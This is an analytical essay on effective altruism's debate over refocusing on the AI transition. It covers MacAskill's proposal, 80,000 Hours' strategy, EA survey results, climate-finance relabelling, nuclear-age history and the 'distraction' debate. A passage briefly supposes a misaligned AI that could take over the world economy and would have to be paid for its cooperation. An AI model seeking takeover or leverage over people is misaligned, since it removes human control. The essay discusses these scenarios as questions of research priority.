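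In practice, Coefficient Giving doesn't use the influence test on bednets. When it raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion, its main reason was that it expected more money from other donors later. A secondary reason was that safe transformative AI could make the world so rich that it would need less aid. That reason is closer to the robustness test, and Coefficient Giving didn't argue in the announcement that bednets make AI safer. Two of its leaders disagree about whether lower-risk, better-evidenced grants deserve extra credit for diversification. Alexander Berger thinks they deserve a little, while Otis Reid thinks the ordinary funding bar already accounts for it.

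*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* (2026) argues that AI wealth and short timelines now determine how much funders spend on bednets and vitamin A. Its author runs a global health fund and admits having a stake in where donors give next. Even if the author is right, funders still choose the health programmes by their benefits to people.

A donor who wants to give the influence test some weight could use it to choose between programmes that are otherwise about equally good. If two health programmes each save 200 lives, and one also trains staff to detect new diseases, she should fund that one. If the programme with the training saved only 150 lives, then to choose it she would have to believe that the training improves humanity's chances by at least one in 160 million, and no study could show whether it does.

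## Should effective altruism reorganise itself around the AI transition?

In October 2025 William MacAskill proposed that effective altruists give much of their attention to the AI transition. 80,000 Hours had gone further that March, when it decided to do hardly any new work on other causes. A funder can split its money between bednets and AI without deciding which matters more, but this is harder for a movement's introductory courses and careers advisers, because newcomers have little time and want to know what to work on.

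MacAskill adapted *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* from a memo for a meeting of people who coordinate the movement. By then, AI safety had become a field with its own institutions, and its student groups were often displacing EA groups on university campuses. MacAskill rejects two reactions to this. Many people who work on AI safety see EA as a legacy movement that showed them early how important AI would be and can now fade away. He thinks they have stopped looking for neglected problems too soon. Others want EA to return to its original causes, which he thinks would mean keeping its old priorities in a world that has changed.

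### Sixteen causes instead of five

EA's usual menu has five items: global health and development, factory farming, AI safety, biosecurity, and "meta" work such as building up the movement itself. MacAskill would keep all of them and add eleven:

- AI systems themselves: their character (how a model should behave, and when it should refuse), the welfare of digital minds, and the economic and political rights of AIs.
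- How people think and decide: persuasion by AI, and the use of AI for better reasoning and coordination.
- Who holds power: AI-enabled coups, the preservation of democracy, and gradual disempowerment.
- The long run: the governance of space, risks of suffering on a vast scale, and "macrostrategy", which studies the big picture.

MacAskill gave an example of such work in an interview with Wiblin (2026) on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Suppose a misaligned AI has a 50% chance of taking over a world economy that he values, very roughly, at a quadrillion dollars. If every dollar is worth the same to it, nobody could buy its cooperation for less than $500 trillion. An AI that developers had trained to be as risk-averse about money as people are might accept far less. But people would first have to make their promise to pay credible, which is difficult because no court enforces contracts with an AI.

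MacAskill also says roughly how much of the movement's effort he has in mind:

- At least 30% of the curriculum would cover causes outside AI safety, biosecurity, animal welfare and global health.
- About half of EA's online public debate would be about making the transition to a society with AGI go well.
- About 15% of members would work mainly on the newer causes, rising to 30% or more over time. At least half would consider moving into them within a few years.

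His main argument is that these causes are neglected. Fellowships train a steady supply of AI safety researchers, and some employers offer them around $1 million a year including equity. Most of the newer causes have almost no entry route, and a public campaigner earns much less and gets more hate. He also thinks the AI-related causes outside technical alignment and biosecurity are together at least as important as those two. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker wrote in the comments that the funder was open to funding more of these topics than it received applications for, which suggests people are scarcer than money. But some of the causes are less neglected than others. Other commenters pointed out that several organisations already defend democracy, and that AI ethicists outside EA have long worked on some of the same questions.

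MacAskill's biggest caution is that the new causes can't yet absorb many people. He compares them with AI takeover risk in about 2014, when people discussed the problem a good deal but few organisations could hire anyone to work on it. He therefore expects most interested people to start in other careers and switch later. He also sees a reasonable chance that AI won't outperform people within ten years, and wants EA to be doing well in that case. He treats his own focus on AI as a plan for the next five years.

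His other worry is that EA has run out of exciting ideas. He blames this partly on a habit of protecting EA's reputation, which grew after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of its biggest donors. For now he thinks EA's culture needs more work than its growth does, and half playfully borrows a formula from economics to explain why:

value produced = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)

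K is money, L is people's work, and A is culture, institutions and knowledge. If money and work both double, an improvement in A is worth twice as much as before, or less if, as MacAskill thinks, each further addition of money and people achieves less. He expects billions of dollars in new donations, so he wants people to work out now how to use them well.

### Solving one problem or halving two

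Toby Ord used an example in the comments to argue that the longer list could matter even to people who think AI will probably take over. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a misaligned AI takes over and, if it doesn't, a 90% chance that people waste most of the future's value. The chance of a very good future is then 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Eliminating either risk would raise it to 10%, but halving both would raise it to about 30% (0.55 × 0.55).

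MacAskill pointed out that this depends on the numbers. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 10% and the other problems would destroy only half of the future's value, the expected value is 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of what was possible. Eliminating takeover risk raises that to 50%, while halving both problems raises it to only 41%. He still prefers to work on a mixture, because halving two problems is probably easier than eliminating one.

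A person choosing a career can do neither, and has to compare much smaller steps. On MacAskill's numbers, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point adds half a point to the expected value of the future, while cutting the other losses by one point adds a tenth. The newer causes are therefore the better choice only if the same amount of work would cut those losses by more than five times as many points. That is quite possible in a field where almost nobody works, but each cause needs its own argument, and for some of them MacAskill has offered little more than a list.

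### Doers, philosophers and a pause

Nick Laing objected that MacAskill was judging the movement by its ideas and overlooking what it does. GiveWell, for example, had raised $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy. Laing warned that people who moved to the next cause too quickly would waste hard-won experience. MacAskill answered that EA asks how to do the most good, and that the world will probably change more in the next two decades than in the last two centuries, so the old priorities are unlikely to remain right. His answer is a good reason to offer students a wider choice of causes, but it is less convincing for someone who has spent ten years learning to run malaria programmes.

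Wei Dai, a writer on AI alignment, doubts that anyone can solve problems such as AI welfare in time without a decades-long pause in AI development. He fears that a movement whose members make their living working on such problems will become overconfident in its solutions and make a pause harder to achieve. MacAskill also favours slowing down, but thinks the first months matter most. He thinks going from six months to a year brings at least as much benefit as going from ten years to twenty.

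Wei Dai's reply was that this may be wrong if several problems all have to be solved. To illustrate, he supposed that each problem has an even chance of a solution without a pause, and that every decade of pause halves the chance of failure:

| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 87.5% | 59% |

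The second decade helps half as much as the first when there is a single problem to solve, but slightly more than the first when there are four independent problems. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the case for a short pause depends on how many things have to go right. MacAskill's list has eleven new entries, though not every one has to be solved completely.

Some people who already work on the new topics don't want a large influx from EA. A researcher on gradual disempowerment wrote that they wouldn't press a button that doubled the number of people in these areas if all the newcomers leaned towards consequentialism (judging actions by their results). The researcher argued that people with that leaning tend to think in terms of individuals and may overlook how AI changes cultures and institutions. Another commenter thought that feedback in these young fields is so weak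 that an ordinary recruit could easily do harm, and that effective altruists overrate speculative philosophy because they enjoy it.

MacAskill doesn't want EA to be the only community doing this work, but says hardly anyone else is. He compares it with early work on AI alignment, which also came almost entirely from EA and the neighbouring rationalist community. The comparison can also count against EA, because another commenter complained that some people who rose through the movement are now trying to speed AI up.

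The most sweeping objection came from a commenter who put the chance of AGI by 2032 below 0.1%, mainly because of what language models still couldn't do in 2025. The superforecasters this commenter cited had given a higher figure, 1% by 2030, even before ChatGPT existed. Progress in 2026 has made such confidence harder to defend, but MacAskill's plan would still be premature if AGI were thirty years away.

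### 80,000 Hours makes its bet

80,000 Hours (2025) said it would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI. In 2024, 12 of the 38 episodes (32%) on its main podcast feed were about AI, and it tentatively planned to raise the share to about 80% over the following two years. It also became more selective about listing jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate on its job board. It kept its general career guide and older articles, and it still covers pandemics and nuclear weapons where they are relevant to a world with AGI.

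Staff gave practical reasons for the change. They thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, their website didn't convey that urgency, and they had too few writers to cover AI well alongside everything else.

Readers had little warning. An organiser at the University of Chicago said his group ended its introductory course by asking students to sign up for advice from 80,000 Hours, and would probably have to send them elsewhere. One commenter wanted more notice but thought other advisers could fill the gap. A staff member said 80,000 Hours had been talking about the change for more than a year, but that did little to help student groups that first heard of it in March. Laing also found the announcement tone-deaf towards people who work on other causes, and the chief executive apologised for the hurt.

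Several commenters wanted a separate organisation for AI careers, so that 80,000 Hours could keep advising people on every cause. Staff replied that this would take a lot of work when time might be short, and that they wanted their main website to reflect what they believed. Another commenter argued that EA needs an organisation that advises across causes and that 80,000 Hours is the obvious candidate, while a different one argued that AI needs a capable careers organisation immediately and that only 80,000 Hours already had the staff. If both are right, 80,000 Hours should do whichever job would be harder for another organisation to do. In 2025 that was arguably AI, because Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers already gave other careers advice, though to far fewer people.

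The narrower focus may also put off newcomers. In an earlier *EA Survey*, 31.5% of members thought they would probably not have joined if EA had supported different causes. If 80,000 Hours lost that share of its audience, the remaining readers would have to do about 46% more good on average to make up for it. Its staff think this is possible because some careers do far more good than others, and they hope the urgency of AI will attract older readers.

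80,000 Hours gave no clear condition for changing course. It said the threshold would be "reasonably high" and planned to work out which signs would show that the strategy was going wrong, but it named none. It has since replaced "AGI by 2030" with "within the next decade", and now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period more than a 50% chance. The longer timeline weakens the argument that there was no time to build a separate organisation, though it doesn't refute the strategy. The new forecast would have been a natural occasion to publicly reconsider the decision not to build one.

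### What does "principles-first" rule out?

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports local groups and runs conferences, has called its approach "principles-first" since 2024. It aims to teach people to compare problems impartially and by scale, whatever causes they then choose. MacAskill agrees with this approach but worries that people use the phrase as an excuse to keep their existing causes. His essay doesn't give a prominent example, and one reader asked him for one.

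In response to the 80,000 Hours announcement, a member of the Centre's leadership said that 80,000 Hours staff were putting EA's principles into practice, even if others might reach different conclusions. So the same principles can apparently lead to five causes, to sixteen, or to AI alone. MacAskill compares this with Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups from any industry but, by his estimate, has recently given about 90% of its places to AI companies. The only figure he could find a source for was "over 50%" in early 2024. The comparison illustrates how an impartial investor can end up with a very lopsided portfolio. But Y Combinator finds out within years which companies made money, whereas people in EA may never learn whether work on space governance did any good.

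The critic who wrote that the soul of EA was in trouble fears that means will replace ends. For example, an AI policy group might tone down its talk of extinction to gain influence, hire people who never shared the concern, and find years later that it no longer wants to use the influence as planned. To guard against this, the critic suggests that people regularly compare their project with something as certain and horrible as factory farming and explain why theirs matters more.

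Arden Koehler, who runs the 80,000 Hours website, answered that every organisation needs a proxy for doing good. 80,000 Hours used to aim for better career changes in general, and now aims for careers that help AGI go well. She denied that the analysis was finished, and said the chief executive had recently spent several weeks comparing problems such as AI-enabled coups, digital minds and misalignment. This is good evidence that her colleagues still compare problems within AI, but not that they still compare AI with malaria or caged hens, which was the critic's main concern.

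People who no longer mention EA may still be acting on its ideas. Claire Zabel, who had advised recruiters in 2022 to talk more about existential risk and less about EA, agreed with MacAskill that this shift had gone too far. But she said most of the movement's former intellectual core still held its values and had decided that promoting EA wasn't the best way to act on them.

### What members thought in 2024

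In *EA Survey 2024*, members of the EA community were much less focused on AI than 80,000 Hours is now. Pedersen and Moss asked about 1,850 people how much of EA's resources each cause should get. Respondents could call more than one cause a top priority.

| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% | about 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | about 70% |
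| Animal welfare | 21% | about 55% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

Global health clearly ranked first in 2015. Ratings for AI risks and animal welfare have risen steadily since the survey began to include them, and are the only ones to have risen since 2022. Ratings for climate change and mental health fell to their lowest so far.

In *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan reports that survey respondents thought EA should give, on average, 35.0% of its resources to longtermist causes, 36.6% to people in the near term and 24.3% to animals. Highly engaged members allocated 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to people in the near term, while less engaged members allocated 29.7% and 45.8%. Engagement may change people's minds, but members who disagree with the leading organisations may also drift away, and a single survey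 can't distinguish these explanations.

The survey also took place before both the 80,000 Hours announcement and MacAskill's essay, so it can't show how members reacted to either. It had only one category for AI risks, so it doesn't show how many members would support work on AI character or digital minds.

According to MacAskill's interview with Wiblin, effective giving had grown by 40–50% in a year, to about $1.8 billion, and the community by about 20%. These more recent figures suggest that the movement isn't fading, but they don't show whether its members still compare causes.

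### Following the evidence, or no longer looking

If effective altruism moves most of its people into AI, it may be doing exactly what its principles require, or it may have stopped comparing causes. Outsiders would find these hard to tell apart as long as the news about AI pointed in one direction. The difference should show in how the movement responds when forecasters expect advanced AI to arrive later, when a safety programme fails, or when someone finds an unusually cheap way to help hens.

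Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* found that 42% of members had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57% had left global poverty, and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. Movement in one direction doesn't prove that members are dogmatic, since the evidence may favour that direction. But if nobody left AI for another cause even after several years of disappointing progress, it would be hard to believe that members were still weighing the alternatives.

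Another sign is whether anyone publishes comparisons between causes in which AI could rank below another cause. A commenter on MacAskill's essay said that EA now does relatively little research across causes and mostly compares projects within one cause. The EA Forum's debate week in March 2026 was a more hopeful sign, because participants openly doubted whether an AI transition that goes well for people would help animals at all. Coefficient Giving's large commitments to GiveWell that year also show that at least one big funder hasn't settled on a single cause.

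MacAskill's percentages are in some tension with this kind of openness. If organisers aim for half of all debate to be about the transition, the amount of discussion is no longer evidence of how important members think it is. Organisers would do better to treat the percentages as a temporary correction and drop them once members have considered the new causes fairly. MacAskill's five-year limit on his own plan is a more useful model, since it sets a time for him to reconsider it.

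80,000 Hours could reasonably bet on AI as long as other organisations didn't all do the same. A student who cares about malaria can still get advice elsewhere, and some of the best people for AI work may arrive through other causes, as Karnofsky did. The Centre for Effective Altruism and the university groups therefore have more reason to stay broad than 80,000 Hours. They could add MacAskill's causes to their courses without promising that any will still be there in 2030. The next survey could then list those causes separately and repeat the questions about who has changed their mind and why.

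## What do climate mainstreaming and the nuclear age teach?

Effective altruists aren't the first to hear that one issue affects everything they do. Campaigners have said this about climate change to aid agencies for decades, and physicists said it about the atomic bomb to the world in 1946. Both claims are old enough that we can compare them with what people did afterwards.

Aid agencies responded to climate change with mainstreaming, which means requiring every department or programme to take a particular concern into account. Even a road engineer with no special interest in the climate has to consider it. A funder who accepted the context claim might well introduce something similar for AI.

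### How mainstreaming works

Officials screen a planned project for climate risk, for example by asking whether a bridge would survive the floods they expect in 2050. They also record whether the project has a climate aim, either cutting emissions (mitigation) or coping with the effects of warming (adaptation).

Governments record these aims with the Rio markers, named after the environmental conventions of 1992. Shine and Campillo (2016), in *The Role of Development Finance in Climate Action Post-2015*, date the mitigation marker to 1998 and the adaptation marker to 2010. A project scores 2 if the climate aim is fundamental to its design, 1 if the aim is explicit but isn't the main reason for the project, and 0 if officials looked for a climate aim and found none (OECD, *Official development assistance for climate in 2022*, 2024).

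The score covers the whole project, however small the climate part is. The European Commission counts 0%, 40% or 100% of the project's budget as climate spending, depending on the score. Suppose a €10 million irrigation scheme includes €200,000 of flood protection and scores 1. It adds €4 million to the climate total, twenty times what the flood protection costs. The OECD itself warns that totals based on the markers are only approximate.

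Development banks instead add up the cost of the parts of a project that serve a climate aim, and they set targets. The World Bank aimed for 35% of its funding to be climate finance between 2021 and 2025, raised the target to 45% in 2023 and reached 48% in 2025, as Gabbatiss (2026) reports in *Q&A*. In the financial years 2023 and 2024, the bank tagged 751 projects for adaptation and 695 for mitigation. According to the Center for Global Development, it labelled a small part of each of a great many projects as climate finance.

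### A rising share of aid

The share of bilateral aid (aid that governments give directly, not through bodies like the World Bank) with a climate marker has risen from 7% to 27% since 2009, according to Development Initiatives' *Climate finance*. The share is higher excluding debt relief, administration and other spending that can't carry a marker. On that basis, it peaked at 36% in 2023 and fell to 32% in 2024, according to Poondla, Ashmore and colleagues in *Climate*, though the German data are incomplete.

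Most of the increase came from projects that scored 1. Spending on projects that scored 2, where climate was the main purpose, grew only about as fast as total aid.

Some of the rise in reported climate aid comes from better record-keeping. In 2009 officials hadn't checked whether $37.4 billion of aid had climate aims, and they didn't mark a project to plant trees for renewable energy in Rwanda as climate aid. Development Initiatives estimates that bilateral climate aid rose about fivefold between 2009 and 2022, but just under threefold if the unchecked aid had the same mix of aims as the checked aid.

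Donors have also widened their definitions. Development Initiatives trained a language model on the projects that Britain's foreign ministry counted as climate finance in 2022, then applied it to projects from earlier years. By 2022 standards, the ministry's climate finance had grown by 7% since 2016, compared with 34% in the official figures.

In *Consistent and Replicable Estimation of Bilateral Climate Finance*, Toetzke, Stünzi and Egli (2022) applied one standard to all donors by training a model on 1,500 projects they had classified by hand and running it on 2.7 million aid projects. According to Development Initiatives' summary, the model found a climate link in about 68% of the projects that scored 2, and its total for climate aid was 64% below the markers' total. Many project descriptions are short or missing, so the model must have missed some real climate projects. But the model's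 errors are unlikely to explain, on their own, why its classifications matched those of Canada and Portugal about 90% of the time and those of Japan only 19% of the time.

Auditors found similar problems across the EU budget, of which aid is a small part. The Commission reported spending €216 billion, or 20% of the 2014–2020 budget, on climate action. The European Court of Auditors' *EU budget’s contribution to climate action overstated* (2022) put the figure at about €144 billion, or 13%. Most of the difference came from farm spending. The Commission had counted 26% of that spending as relevant to the climate, although farm emissions hadn't fallen since 2010.

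After pledging £11.6 billion of climate finance over five years, the British government cut the aid budget that was supposed to provide the money. Relabelling helped it meet the pledge. In 2023 it began to count more spending as climate finance, including 30% of humanitarian aid in the countries most vulnerable to climate change. It also searched its existing programmes for spending it could reclassify. *UK aid's international climate finance commitments*, a review by the aid watchdog ICAI, gives figures for the four main changes. They add up to about £1.7 billion, or 15% of the pledge, and none of it was extra money for developing countries.

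### Was the money new?

Rich countries promised in UN negotiations that climate finance would be "new and additional", but they never agreed what it should be additional to. The Center for Global Development has compared two baselines for 2021. Measured against the share of national income that donors gave in 2009, none of the climate finance was additional, because comparable aid had stayed at about 0.25% of income. Measured against the amount they gave in 2009, up to $40 billion a year was additional.

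*Rich countries met $100bn climate-finance goal by ‘relabelling existing aid’* (Gabbatiss, 2024) reports a later calculation based on the centre's work. Public climate finance reached $94.2 billion in 2022, but total aid had grown by only $67.2 billion since 2009, so at least $27 billion must have come from existing aid. The true figure is probably higher, because the calculation treats every extra dollar of aid as climate money, although some of the growth went to Ukraine and to housing refugees.

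If a ministry relabels an old railway project as climate finance, the railway still gets its money and no clinic closes, so schools and clinics did not necessarily lose the $27 billion. Breakthrough Journal's *It's Time for the World Bank to Scrap Its Climate Finance Targets* makes a charge of this kind, that money was diverted, and Center for Global Development's *Why Is Climate Finance Such a Mess?* cites an estimate by the charity CARE that 52% of climate finance from 2011 to 2020 had previously gone to development budgets. A critic can object that a given dollar did nothing new for the climate or that it was taken from health, but cannot make both objections about the same dollar.

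Miller, Roger and colleagues (2023), in *Where has the money come from to finance rising climate ambition*, found that the rise in climate finance was mostly relabelling. Donors were counting more of their energy and transport investment as climate finance, and sectors less related to climate didn't seem to have been squeezed. In Britain, relabelling even protected some other aid, because humanitarian programmes could now count towards the climate target. The Independent Commission for Aid Impact calculated that Britain's climate pledge would take up 28% of the aid budget under the new counting rules, compared with 35% under the old ones and 83% in a newspaper headline.

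This is only partly reassuring, because once a donor has relabelled all it can, any real increase in climate spending has to come out of other spending unless the total budget grows. Cutting emissions also helps the whole world, not the poor in particular. Hos and Guillaumont Jeanneney (2025), in *The Distorting Effects of Bilateral Climate Finance*, estimate that mitigation made up about 20% of the aid that can carry a marker in 2022–2023, and question whether it should count as aid.

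### A road on Kosrae

Labels matter more because mainstreaming hasn't clearly changed what agencies do. In *Do Climate Targets Affect Lending at the World Bank?*, Kenny (2025) calls the evidence of an effect "suggestive at best" and sees reasons to doubt that it was large. The Center for Global Development also finds that projects with a large climate share don't have lower predicted economic returns for their host countries. So the bank doesn't seem to have sacrificed much development for its target, perhaps because it didn't change its choices much.

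Screening for climate risk can change a project's design. In 2005 the Asian Development Bank published a study of a road on Kosrae, an island in Micronesia. Engineers had designed its drains for 178 millimetres of rain in an hour, which they expected once in 25 years. A climate assessment found that a once-in-25-years storm already brought about 190 millimetres and would probably bring 254 by 2050. The state government accepted a design with bigger drains, which were then built. The new design cost more to build, but the study projected that lower repair costs would make it cheaper overall after about 15 years.

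If a health funder set a target for "AI-relevant" grants, applicants would soon add a paragraph about AI to their proposals, and the funder could probably meet the target without changing any programme. It would learn more by asking each applicant what they would do differently if they didn't expect AI to matter. A malaria charity that answers "nothing" may still deserve the money, since bednets work either way, but the funder shouldn't count the grant as preparation for AI.

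Targets also depend on politics. In June 2026, under pressure from the United States, the World Bank dropped its 45% target, although directors representing most of its shareholders had backed it the year before. The bank extended its climate action plan indefinitely, but Thomas, who once led the bank's evaluation group, argues in *The significance of the World Bank’s climate retreat* (2026) that the plan has lost its binding part. Kenny's findings suggest that lending may not fall much as a direct result, but staff now have less reason to look for climate projects when a powerful shareholder dislikes them.

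### One world or none

The most famous statement that the atomic bomb had changed everything comes from a May 1946 fundraising appeal, in which Albert Einstein asked Americans for $200,000 on behalf of a committee of atomic scientists. He wrote that the power of the atom had "changed everything save our modes of thinking". Two months earlier the Federation of American Scientists had published *One World or None*, in which Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and others explained the bomb to the public. They argued that there was no real defence against it and that other countries would soon build their own. They concluded that nations had to accept some common authority over the bomb or face destruction.

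American policy briefly came close to this. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. The authority would inspect every country, and no government could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and by the end of the year the plan had effectively failed. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

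Not everyone expected such a stark choice. In October 1945 George Orwell came much closer to what happened when he guessed that the bomb would more likely produce a "peace that is no peace" between a few heavily armed states.

### What the bomb changed, and what it didn't

The atomic bomb transformed military strategy. Bernard Brodie, an American strategist, wrote in 1946 that armed forces had so far existed mainly to win wars and would now have to prevent them, an idea that became the basis of nuclear deterrence. Diplomats negotiated for decades over limits on nuclear testing and the spread of nuclear weapons. The new Atomic Energy Commission and the armed forces became the main funders of American physics.

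Civil defence changed less than its leaflets suggested. American schoolchildren practised hiding under their desks, but Congress repeatedly refused to pay for large public shelters.

Public health work mostly continued as before in the nuclear age. On 1 July 1946, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll and opened the agency in Atlanta that later became the Centers for Disease Control (CDC). The agency's main job was to fight malaria, which it had eliminated from the country by 1951. A malaria officer there could have fully agreed with Einstein's appeal and still had no reason to do his job differently. Three weeks after the agency opened, 61 states signed the constitution of the World Health Organization. The Soviet Union proposed a global campaign against smallpox in 1958, the United States later became one of the campaign's main supporters, and the last natural case occurred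 in 1977.

The Cold War did affect his agency in other ways. In 1951 the agency won money for a new corps of disease detectives, partly because officials feared a biological attack during the Korean War. The detectives spent most of their time on polio and other ordinary outbreaks. Development aid became a way to compete with the Soviet Union for allies, but this had more to do with the rivalry than with nuclear weapons.

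The scientists' early certainty was partly wrong. Eighty years later, the world has no common authority over nuclear weapons, and there has been no nuclear war since 1945. Optimists were wrong too. In 1954 the head of the Atomic Energy Commission predicted electricity "too cheap to meter", but nuclear power now supplies about 9% of the world's electricity. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 could have ended in nuclear war, so the scientists did not necessarily exaggerate the danger. But they misjudged how governments would respond to the bomb, even though it already existed. People who forecast the effects of transformative AI also have to guess what the technology will be.

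### Who pays to prevent nuclear war?

There are still about 12,000 nuclear warheads, but private funding to reduce the risk has shrunk. The MacArthur Foundation had supported such work since the 1980s and become one of its largest private funders. It decided to leave the field by the end of 2023, after an outside evaluation suggested that it was unlikely to reach its main goal of reducing the world's stocks of material for bombs. People in the field estimate that philanthropic funding fell from roughly $50 million a year to roughly $30 million after the exit. Between MacArthur's decision and its last grants, Russia invaded Ukraine and made nuclear threats.

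MacArthur's reasoning was defensible, because a foundation shouldn't keep paying for a goal it thinks it can't reach. But one board's change of mind still removed much of the private funding for work on a large and possibly growing problem. Work on AI risk could lose funding in the same way if a few funders became discouraged.

The two histories also suggest that separate budgets help protect older causes. Malaria control in 1946 had its own agency and money, so nobody had to justify it as a way to prevent nuclear war. Climate finance and development aid shared one budget, and people have argued ever since about which is paying for the other. Coefficient Giving's separate budgets for health and catastrophic risk are closer to the 1946 arrangement. They keep bednet funding from depending on an argument about AI, but either cause could still lose money if a donor left.

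### Is AI like the bomb or the climate?

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021) studied the years around the Baruch Plan for lessons about powerful technologies. They found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when people are frightened enough, but that the support may be weak and partly cynical. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in 2026 is far more modest than what Baruch proposed.

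Comparisons between AI and climate change have mostly concerned scientific advice. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman (2023), for example, called for a body on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel. Climate mainstreaming would be harder to copy. Agencies have trouble counting climate money even though they can measure emissions in tonnes and rainfall in millimetres, and there is no such unit for how well a school programme prepares its pupils for AI.

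Others reject the nuclear comparison. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than like a weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be impractical to try to stop AI from spreading, as governments do with nuclear weapons, and would rather make society more resilient to misuse. Both objections are strongest for AI used in ordinary work and weaker for a superintelligence that only a few companies could build, because governments could at least find the data centres.

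For most charities, the bigger difference is that AI is also a tool. Nuclear weapons and climate change gave health workers almost nothing they could use, although reactors did supply radioactive isotopes for medicine. A charity can use AI to translate advice or analyse a trial, so it has reason to change its work even if AI never becomes dangerous. It doesn't need a target to adopt a tool that saves money, but it is much less likely to plan for lost tax revenue or a coup without outside pressure, because those plans cost money now and may never be needed.

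DDT was the new technology that did change the malaria officer's job in the 1940s. It was a cheap insecticide that killed mosquitoes for months after workers sprayed it on a wall. It worked so well that in 1955 the World Health Organization adopted a plan to eradicate malaria that relied heavily on spraying. Mosquitoes evolved resistance, money ran short, and in 1969 the organisation gave up worldwide eradication as a near-term goal. By then malaria research had been neglected for years because many people had assumed the disease would soon be gone. A health funder who expects AI to deliver a malaria vaccine by 2033 could make the same mistake by letting its other malaria work run down before the vaccine exists.

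## Does the focus on AI take attention and money from present problems?

Critics of the focus on advanced AI fear that it leads people to neglect present problems, much as faith in DDT once led people to neglect malaria research. These critics say the focus could lower public concern about present harms, take up regulators' time, redirect donors' money, or draw skilled people away from other work. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a foundation might double its AI grants without making voters less worried about deepfakes.

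### The critics' case

Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender argue in the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that the real threat from AI is what it already does, including wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care. They accuse AI companies of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". In their view this also serves the companies, whose executives met President Biden in 2023, hinted at apocalyptic dangers and made only voluntary commitments, which Hanna and Bender call toothless.

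Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues report in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that Timnit Gebru, who founded Hanna's institute, regards talk of extinction as a diversion tactic by the same people who have invested in AI companies. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Émile Torres traced the pursuit of AGI to a group of ideologies, including effective altruism and longtermism, that they think have roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They argued that developers use the language of safety to avoid accountability for systems that harm marginalised people, and that rather than pursue AGI, engineers should build systems for defined tasks, which they can test.

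*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the best explanation of how the diversion might work. Governments pass only so many laws a year, and researchers can't study every danger at once. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so a whole society can end up focusing on one issue. Rules written with superintelligence in mind may even conflict with other rules. For instance, limits on releasing models openly might help contain a rogue AI but make it harder to keep AI systems transparent or prevent monopolies. Richards and colleagues also worry about the effect on causes outside AI, such as climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They want some research on extinction to continue, but object to making it a global priority.

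Their argument depends on extinction being very unlikely. They compare it to an asteroid strike, which the world spends little on preventing because other problems are more pressing. Someone who thought AI had a one-in-twenty chance of killing everyone could accept the comparison and conclude that preventing this deserves far more money than it gets. So part of the disagreement about diversion is about the size of the risk, which can't be settled by counting grants or headlines.

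The suspicion about motives applies to both sides. One of Richards's co-authors is a vice president at Google, and Nick Clegg made a similar complaint about speculative predictions when he was a senior executive at Meta. A company can gain from calling extinction a distraction, because that is an argument against strict rules for its largest models. It can also gain from talking about extinction if that makes its product sound powerful. Swoboda and colleagues think the second approach would be risky, since frightened politicians tend to regulate.

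### Five headlines and 10,800 readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about AI as a threat to humanity makes people less concerned about its present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about AI as a threat to humanity, another only about its present harms, and another only about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

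Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely it was to happen, and how much it would matter. Those who had read about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings for present harms were also higher, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second difference could easily be chance after allowing for the number of hypotheses in the study. People in the third experiment considered present harms more likely than catastrophes, whatever they had read.

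One result supported the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk thought present harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for multiple tests, this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points that was indistinguishable from zero, and its margin of error makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. If headlines about extinction reduce concern for present harms, the effect is probably small.

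We can't learn much about institutions from these experiments, however. A participant can rate both kinds of risk ten out of ten, but a newspaper has only one front page and a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hearings. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions right after people read five headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. Their main results also compare AI harms with each other, so they don't show whether readers cared less about problems unrelated to AI, such as malaria. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

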